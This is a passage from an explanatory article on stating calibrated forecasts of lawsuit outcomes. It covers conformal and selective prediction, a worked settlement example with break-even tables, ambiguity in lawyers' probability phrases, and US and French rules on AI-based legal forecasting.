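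The threshold should depend on the cost of mistakes. Saka's rule is to accept the model's answer when its chance of being wrong is no more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a lawyer's review costs $1,000 and a wrong answer costs $50,000, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 98%. The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

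Santosh and colleagues studied selective prediction on European human-rights cases in 2024. They tested all 80 combinations of five language models, four training methods and four confidence measures on three tasks. The usual confidence measure, the model's highest probability, did worse than measures based on running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Penalizing the model in training for being more confident in worse answers than in better ones helped. Adding the ECE as a training penalty made both the confidence measures and the predictions worse.

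Their scores depend only on whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that was 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one would get a perfect score despite being badly overconfident. The study therefore shows how to choose which cases to refer, but a client still can't assume the model's percentage is accurate.

### Conformal prediction

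Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, replaces a single forecast with a set of possible outcomes. The developer supplies a model, a set of resolved cases and the share of sets that should contain the true outcome, say 90%. The procedure is short:

1. For each resolved case, take 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A large number means the model was surprised.
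2. Sort these numbers. With 99 cases and a 90% target, take the 90th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new case, include every outcome whose number is within the limit.

If the limit is 0.70, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a plaintiff an 80% chance of winning, the set is "win" alone. If it gives a 60% chance, the set is "win or lose". A forecast of 55% settlement, 35% loss and 10% win produces the set "settlement or loss".

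The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same pool as the 99 old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This doesn't require a calibrated model or even a good one, though a poor model produces larger sets. In Saka's test, with a target of 90%, the sets contained the true outcome 91% of the time for Opus and 92% for GPT-5.5.

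A client can easily misread this guarantee because the set "win or lose", which is always right but uninformative, counts toward the 90%. If 60% of clients get that set, the other 40% can get a single answer that is right only 75% of the time, and the total is still 90%. In Saka's larger test, with the target at 95%, an ordinary conformal method gave a single answer in 29% of cases, and those answers were right 86% of the time.

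The guarantee is also an average over all types of case. If 900 contract sets out of 1,000 are right 95% of the time and 100 employment sets are right 45% of the time, the average is 90%, even though most of the employment sets are wrong. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a proof for settings in which no two cases are exactly alike. A method that guaranteed a 90% chance of being right in every case, whatever the data, would have to include each possible outcome at least 90% of the time, so most clients would get a set containing both "win" and "lose".

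The guarantee also holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose plaintiffs have won 90% of the time on a certain type of claim, and the model's set for it has contained only "win". If a new ruling lowers that rate to 60%, the model will keep predicting "win" at a stated level of 90% until the developer collects new outcomes.

### A system that cleared 14% of cases

Saka combined these parts into a more careful system. It recalibrates the score for each case and uses separate thresholds for "violation" and "no violation", set so that the error rate among accepted answers should stay below a chosen limit. Saka tested the system on the word-count model's scores for all 1,000 European cases, randomly splitting the cases 200 times into 500 for setting the thresholds and 500 for testing.

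| Target accuracy of 95% | Ordinary conformal method | Saka's system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases cleared automatically | 29% | 14% |
| Accuracy on cleared cases | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Would-be errors sent to a lawyer | 72% | 96% |

The 96.8% accuracy is better than chance, but it should be compared with 89.8%, the accuracy of answering "violation" in every case. Out of 1,000 cases, the system answers 140, gets four or five of them wrong and sends the other 860 to a lawyer. Sending a random 86% of cases to a lawyer would catch 86% of the errors. The published figures also imply that, if the system had to answer every case, it would be wrong at least 12% of the time, slightly more often than someone who always answered "violation".

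The error limit held for violations, where the system exceeded it in 1.5% of the 200 trials. For cases without a violation, which a government defending itself before the Court would care about most, the system exceeded the limit in 46% of trials. Each half of the data had only about 50 such cases, and even a rule that got all 50 right could have a true error rate of nearly 6%. Saka acknowledges this and recommends a larger calibration set or a looser target.

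The trials also drew both halves from the same group of cases, so they met the assumption of similarity by design. They can't show whether the 96.8% would hold if the Court's judges or case law changed.

### Clients who get no number

If a forecasting service for civil suits answered only when it put the probability of a win or a loss above 90%, it would rarely answer. Lera and colleagues found that about one document in twenty had a forecast that confident. Most clients who got an answer would have lawyers who could have guessed it.

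Passing the cases a model declines to a lawyer doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because litigators predict their own results poorly. Saka cites mixed evidence on whether people decide better when they see a conformal set. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of UK discrimination law covering consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, argues that declining uncertain cases can burden protected groups disproportionately, and that it is better to show the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain.

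The reason to show the number is stronger when a client is negotiating a settlement. A plaintiff needs a reliable probability much more than a confident one, because she can use it to work out what a trial is worth to her and compare that with an offer. A calibrated 50% serves that purpose, even though selective prediction treats it as a failure because it doesn't identify a likely winner.

Declining makes more sense when a case is unlike any the developer used for calibration, such as the first lawsuit under a new statute. A confidence threshold may miss such a case. The model could give the plaintiff a 95% chance because her complaint resembles successful ones under the old law, and the system would clear the case without review.

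## How to state an honest forecast of a lawsuit

Suppose a supplier sues a customer for $500,000 in unpaid invoices, and the customer replies that the goods were defective. The supplier's lawyer has run the file through a forecasting model. An honest report to her client could read as follows (the case and its figures are invented):

> As of December 1, 2026, there is a 45% chance that your case will settle, a 22% chance that the trial court will order the customer to pay you, and a 33% chance that you will lose. If the court decides the case, your chance of winning is 40%. Between 2021 and 2025, this court decided 300 claims for unpaid goods, and suppliers won 35% of them. The model we used puts your chance a little higher because the customer signed for the delivery. Of 93 earlier plaintiffs who were given about a 40% chance by the model and whose cases were decided by a court, 37 won.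 With that many cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The forecast does not take into account the customer's test results or anything about the witnesses. An independent inspection of the goods could raise the 40% to about 60% or lower it to about 20%.

### The parts of the statement

Each outcome in the forecast is an event that somebody can check later. Both sides accept the invoice total, so a win means a judgment for the full $500,000. A withdrawal after a private payment counts as a settlement, even if the docket shows only a dismissal. The forecast excludes appeals. It is dated so that the client knows what information it could have used. If the client wanted to know where the case would stand at the end of 2027, the lawyer would have to add a fourth outcome, "still open".

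The three chances add up to 100%, and the 40% is 22/(22 + 33). The sum is worth checking because attorneys in experiments who judged the components of a case separately generally gave chances that added up to more than 100%. The words "if the court decides" have to stay next to the 40% because parties don't choose at random which disputes to settle.

Stating the reference class lets the client see where the forecast started. Giving its size as well as its win rate makes it harder to pick a flattering group. Suppose the customer complained of defects in only 20 of the 300 earlier claims, and suppliers won 11 of those. That 55% comes from more similar cases, but with only 20 of them the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The rate for all 300 is uncertain by only about five points either way. A lawyer who reports the 55% without saying that it comes from 20 cases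 makes it look more reliable than it is.

The forecaster's record has to cover only forecasts near 40% that were made before the rulings, not overall accuracy. If the model had ten such cases and four wins, its true win rate in cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and the client should hear that too. The 45% chance of settlement needs a separate record, which is easier to build because every finished case counts toward it.

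In the last part, the lawyer tells the client what information is missing and how much it could change the forecast. Her two possible forecasts after the inspection, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to today's forecast. If the inspector is equally likely to find the goods sound or defective, 60% and 20% average to 40%, which matches today's forecast. If the lawyer instead expected 60% after a good report and 50% after a bad one, her forecast today should be 55%.

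### What the forecast means for an offer

Going to judgment would cost the supplier another $60,000, which he would not recover even if he won. On average, a judgment is therefore worth

0.40 × $500,000 − $60,000 = $140,000

At a 30% chance of winning it is worth $90,000, and at 50% it is worth $190,000. The lawyer can also turn the calculation around and find the chance of winning at which an offer is exactly as good as a judgment:

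Break-even chance = (offer + remaining costs)/claim

| Offer | Break-even chance | Better choice at 40% | Better choice from 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 28% | Refuse | Refuse throughout |
| $150,000 | 42% | Accept | Accept below 42%, refuse above |
| $200,000 | 52% | Accept | Accept throughout |

The client doesn't need a more precise forecast to decide on the lowest and highest offers. If the offer is $150,000, he should know that the advice to accept depends on a difference of two percentage points, which a record of 93 cases can't establish.

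The table compares averages, but the supplier has only one lawsuit. He will end up either $440,000 ahead or $60,000 behind, and the loss is more likely. If losing $60,000 would close his business, he has good reason to accept less than $140,000. The table also leaves out the chance that refusing will bring a better offer.

A client could badly misread a bare "40%". He might take it as his overall chance of winning a judgment, counting the cases that settle. If 45% of such cases settle, that would mean a 73% chance of winning if the court decides (40/55), and going to judgment would seem to be worth about $304,000. He would then turn down an offer of $200,000. If his lawyer instead quoted the overall chance of 22% without explanation, he could make the opposite mistake. Multiplying the claim by 22% and subtracting the costs gives $50,000, so he might accept an offer of $60,000.

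### "Reasonable prospects"

Many lawyers would not give the supplier a percentage. They might tell him that he has "reasonable prospects", and he would have to turn that into a number himself to compare a judgment with an offer. For every ten points his number differs from the one the lawyer had in mind, the apparent value of a judgment changes by $50,000.

Such differences are common. In *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1*, Rothkopf (2018) reports 250 responses to a survey in which lawyers and users of legal advice translated ten stock phrases, including "reasonable prospects", into percentages. People took "significant likelihood" to mean anything from less than 25% to nearly 100%. Users of legal advice tended to give the phrases higher percentages than lawyers did. In one of Rothkopf's illustrations, a lawyer says "good prospects" and means 55%, while the client understands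 73%. With $500,000 at stake, that 18-point gap changes the expected value by $90,000. If lawyers are already overconfident, clients who read their phrases too generously will overestimate their chances even more.

Lawyers don't fully agree with each other either. In a further analysis of the survey by Balance Legal Capital, the litigation funder that Rothkopf manages, solicitors' numbers for the phrases averaged about six points higher than barristers'. "Serious possibility" meant 54% to solicitors and 41% to barristers. "Reasonable prospects" was one of the two phrases on which the groups' averages were closest, but individuals within each group may still disagree widely about it. The funder has an interest in getting numbers from lawyers, and respondents chose to take part, so the exact figures may not hold for all lawyers.

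Research outside law has found the same problem for decades. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find*, reviews this work for lawyers. Across several studies, the average meaning of "likely" ranged from 63% to 77%, and that of "possible" from 27% to 55%. Individual interpretations vary more than these averages. In one study, financial analysts put "unlikely" anywhere from 5% to 45%. If the supplier heard that he was "unlikely" to win, a judgment would be worth −$35,000 to him at 5% and $165,000 at 45%.

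The meaning of a probability word also depends on what is at stake. Fore describes a survey in which more than half of the jurors said a sexual offender with a 1% chance of reoffending was "likely" to do so. In an experiment with a legal setting, Juanchich and Villejoubert found that speakers chose a probability phrase based on how prone to guilt a person seemed, as well as on the numerical probability. A lawyer who believes her client is in the right may therefore choose a stronger word for the same 40% chance.

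People can also misjudge probabilities stated as numbers. Fore cites evidence that almost a quarter of college-educated adults can't say whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the highest risk. People also react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to the equivalent 90% chance of surviving. A lawyer can reduce this framing effect by stating the chances of both winning and losing: "Of 100 cases like this that a court decides, about 40 plaintiffs win and 60 lose."

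A forecaster can test its 40% forecasts by counting how many of those lawsuits the plaintiffs win. One tax lawyer whom Fore quotes objects that probability means little for a lawsuit because nobody can run it many times, but the test only needs many different lawsuits. Some lawyers also object that a percentage implies more precision than legal judgment has. That complaint is fairer, although the wording "reasonable prospects" hides the imprecision instead of measuring it. Vague wording also protects the lawyer, because a client who loses can't easily show that the forecast was wrong.

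Rothkopf claims that stating forecasts as numbers makes them more accurate because it forces the forecaster to think harder. Fore is more cautious and expects numbers mainly to make communication clearer. The survey of US litigators supports Fore's caution, since the lawyers all gave percentages and were still overconfident.

A compromise is to use words with fixed numerical meanings. US tax lawyers come closest to this, distinguishing "will", "more likely than not" and "not frivolous" opinions, among others, and some of the terms have legal consequences. But a separate list of definitions doesn't help much if readers ignore it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) tested several ways of presenting the US intelligence agencies' definitions on 924 people. When the numbers stood in brackets right after the words, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with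 32% when they had no definitions. Since a third of the interpretations were still wrong, a forecast should rely on the number and use words only to support it: "You have a 40% chance if the court decides, so you are more likely to lose than to win."

Balance Legal Capital recommends that lawyers in complex commercial cases put the chance of winning below 35% or above 65% only tentatively and for cogent reasons. This rule would restrain lawyers who say 85% too readily. But where plaintiffs seldom win, as in the US malpractice verdicts, a floor of 35% would make the typical forecast much too high.

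### Should a probability carry a range?

Forecasters disagree about whether "40%" should come with a range such as "30% to 50%". Opponents of the range point out that a probability already expresses uncertainty. If the true chance is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, the supplier wins 40% of the time, and a judgment is worth the average of $90,000 and $190,000, again $140,000. Fore cites Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that a decision maker should treat "between 40 and 80 per cent" the same as 60%, unless some parts of the range are more plausible than others. A range can also let a forecaster avoid being wrong, since nobody can calculate a Brier score for "20% to 80%". And a hopeful client may hear only the upper figure.

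This argument is correct for a client who has to answer today, can learn nothing more and cares only about the average result. It fails when he can still investigate. Suppose the customer offers $150,000, and further research into past cases would show whether the right figure is 30% or 50%, which are equally likely. If it is 30%, the supplier takes the offer. If it is 50%, he refuses and expects $190,000. On average he gets $170,000, which is $20,000 more than the offer, so the research is worth up to $20,000 to him, provided the offer stays open. If he already knew that the chance was exactly 40%, further research of this kind would be worth nothing. The single-number forecast is 40% in both situations, so he needs the range as well to decide whether to keep looking.

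The range matters even more to an insurer or a funder with 1,000 such claims. If the true chance is 40% in every case and the outcomes are independent, luck will rarely move the share of wins by more than three percentage points. But if the model is wrong about all of them in the same direction, the share could be 30% or 50%. Either result would change the average value of a claim by $50,000 and the value of the portfolio by $50 million.

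It is best to give the single number first and then a range whose meaning is clear. The supplier's range comes from 37 wins in 93 cases and is a 95% interval for how often plaintiffs win after such a forecast. It allows for chance in a small sample, but not for a new judge, a new ruling or a change in which disputes settle. New evidence can also move the forecast outside the range. After the inspection, the supplier's chance could be 20% or 60% without any error in today's forecast.

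### When the award is uncertain too

So far a win has meant the full $500,000. In many lawsuits the court also has to decide how much the plaintiff gets, and a forecast of winning can then make a claim look more valuable than it is. Suppose the customer shows that some of the goods were unusable. If the supplier wins, he now has a 50% chance of getting $500,000, a 30% chance of $300,000 and a 20% chance of $100,000. His chance of winning at all is still 40%:

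| Award | Chance if the court decides | Result after $60,000 in costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | −$60,000 |
| $100,000 | 8% | $40,000 |
| $300,000 | 12% | $240,000 |
| $500,000 | 20% | $440,000 |

A judgment is now worth $84,000 on average instead of $140,000, so a $100,000 offer that he should have refused before is now a good one. A forecast that gave only the average would omit the most important facts for a small business, which are a 60% chance of losing money and a 20% chance of recovering the whole claim.

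A lawyer who can't justify a chance for each amount can give the chances of reaching a few thresholds, such as a 32% chance of at least $300,000. These are yes-or-no forecasts, so she can check their calibration like any other. She should state separately the chance that the customer can't pay, because it affects how much the supplier collects but not what the court decides.

### When to give no number

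A lawyer should not give a percentage if she has no relevant cases, no record and no good way to judge the evidence. Fore quotes a textbook on counseling clients that recommends numerical predictions where practical, but warns lawyers to use percentages only if they can reasonably estimate them.

To be honest in declining to give a number, a lawyer has to tell the client why. If she just says "reasonable prospects" instead, the client will supply a number of his own and may believe that it came from her.

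She can still help him with the offer, because she can calculate the break-even chance without a forecast. Refusing $150,000 makes sense on average only if his chance of winning is above 42%. She can explain which facts would put him above or below that figure. If she is confident that his chance is between 10% and 35%, he should accept, and a more exact figure wouldn't change her advice.

How a lawyer should state a forecast also depends on the audience. Auditors ask a company's lawyers how likely it is to lose pending lawsuits, but a detailed answer could expose confidential advice. Under a 1976 American Bar Association (ABA) policy, lawyers should give auditors a prediction only in the few clear cases where a loss is "probable" or "remote". As Fore explains, a loss is "probable" under the policy when the client's chances of winning are "slight", whereas accounting standards use the word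 for anything "likely to occur". The customer's lawyer, who sees a 40% chance of defeat if the court decides, would therefore normally give the auditor no prediction, and the auditor should not take the lack of one as a sign that the case is safe.

### Duties to clients and limits on forecasters

US lawyers have a professional duty to discuss their clients' chances. The ABA's Model Rules, which states adapt, require lawyers to explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions. A comment to Rule 1.4 lists the "prospects of success" in litigation among the matters to explain, and Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice. None of these rules requires a percentage, and lawyers are not liable for a reasonable judgment on unsettled law that turns out to be wrong. But Fore asks whether a client who misunderstands the forecast can make an informed decision, and the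 evidence on stock phrases makes this a serious question.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued by its ethics committee in July 2024, advises lawyers who use generative AI to understand a tool's limits and to check its output as closely as the task requires. It also advises them to consult the client when the output will influence a significant decision, such as evaluating likely litigation outcomes. The supplier's statement therefore discloses that a model produced the figures. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets the binding rules. A lawyer who simply passes on a model's 40% forecast has not exercised the independent judgment that Rule 2.1 requires.

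Law firms are divided on how far to trust such forecasts. In *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts*, Bardash reports on a survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 US firms in the first quarter of 2026. Asked whether AI could accurately predict case outcomes, 62% said yes, with some limitations; 17% said it was not accurate enough; and 21% were unsure. People in these jobs may be more favorable to AI than their colleagues, and their opinions don't show whether any tool is calibrated. According to Bardash, lawyers use AI predictions more often to confirm their thinking or find holes in it than to calculate the odds. Companies' legal departments seem cautious too. In a survey reported in Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks*, 28% of organizations used predictive analytics to prevent litigation, the lowest share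 for any AI tool used for that purpose.

Vendors that exaggerate can face action under ordinary advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The final order, from February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from making such claims without evidence. The case was about legal services in general, not forecasts, but a vendor that advertises "calibrated" odds without a record to support them runs a similar risk.

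A 2019 French law restricts what a forecast may use by banning the reuse of judges' and court clerks' identities to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, ranking judges carries criminal penalties. The answer also mentions a 2018 official report that proposed a different approach to predictive tools, based on transparency, light public oversight and certification. That approach would come closer to requiring forecasts to be stated honestly, because a ban on using judges' names doesn't show whether the remaining forecasts are calibrated.

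The French ban rules out forecasts like the ones Pre/Dicta sells in the United States, which are based on a named judge's past rulings. The ban probably reduces accuracy less for forecasts of whole lawsuits, where the judge's identity added little to Lera and colleagues' model. A French lawyer can still use the win rate for a type of claim, but should tell the client that it doesn't account for which judge will hear the case.

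The ban has survived recent attempts at reform, but the rules on publishing judges' names have been in dispute. The working group in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) wanted to keep the ban and, almost unanimously, to remove judges' names from decisions published online. A government bill then proposed hiding the names, but in June 2026 deputies adopted an amendment to delete that part of the bill. The amendment's sponsors, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), argued in *Amendement N° 26* that well-funded companies could rebuild the missing information in private databases while citizens and independent researchers lost access. The deletion was not yet final, because the Assembly was due to vote on the whole bill on July 7, according to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026). The article containing the ban was still in force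 later in July, as Predictice's *Code de l'organisation judiciaire* shows.
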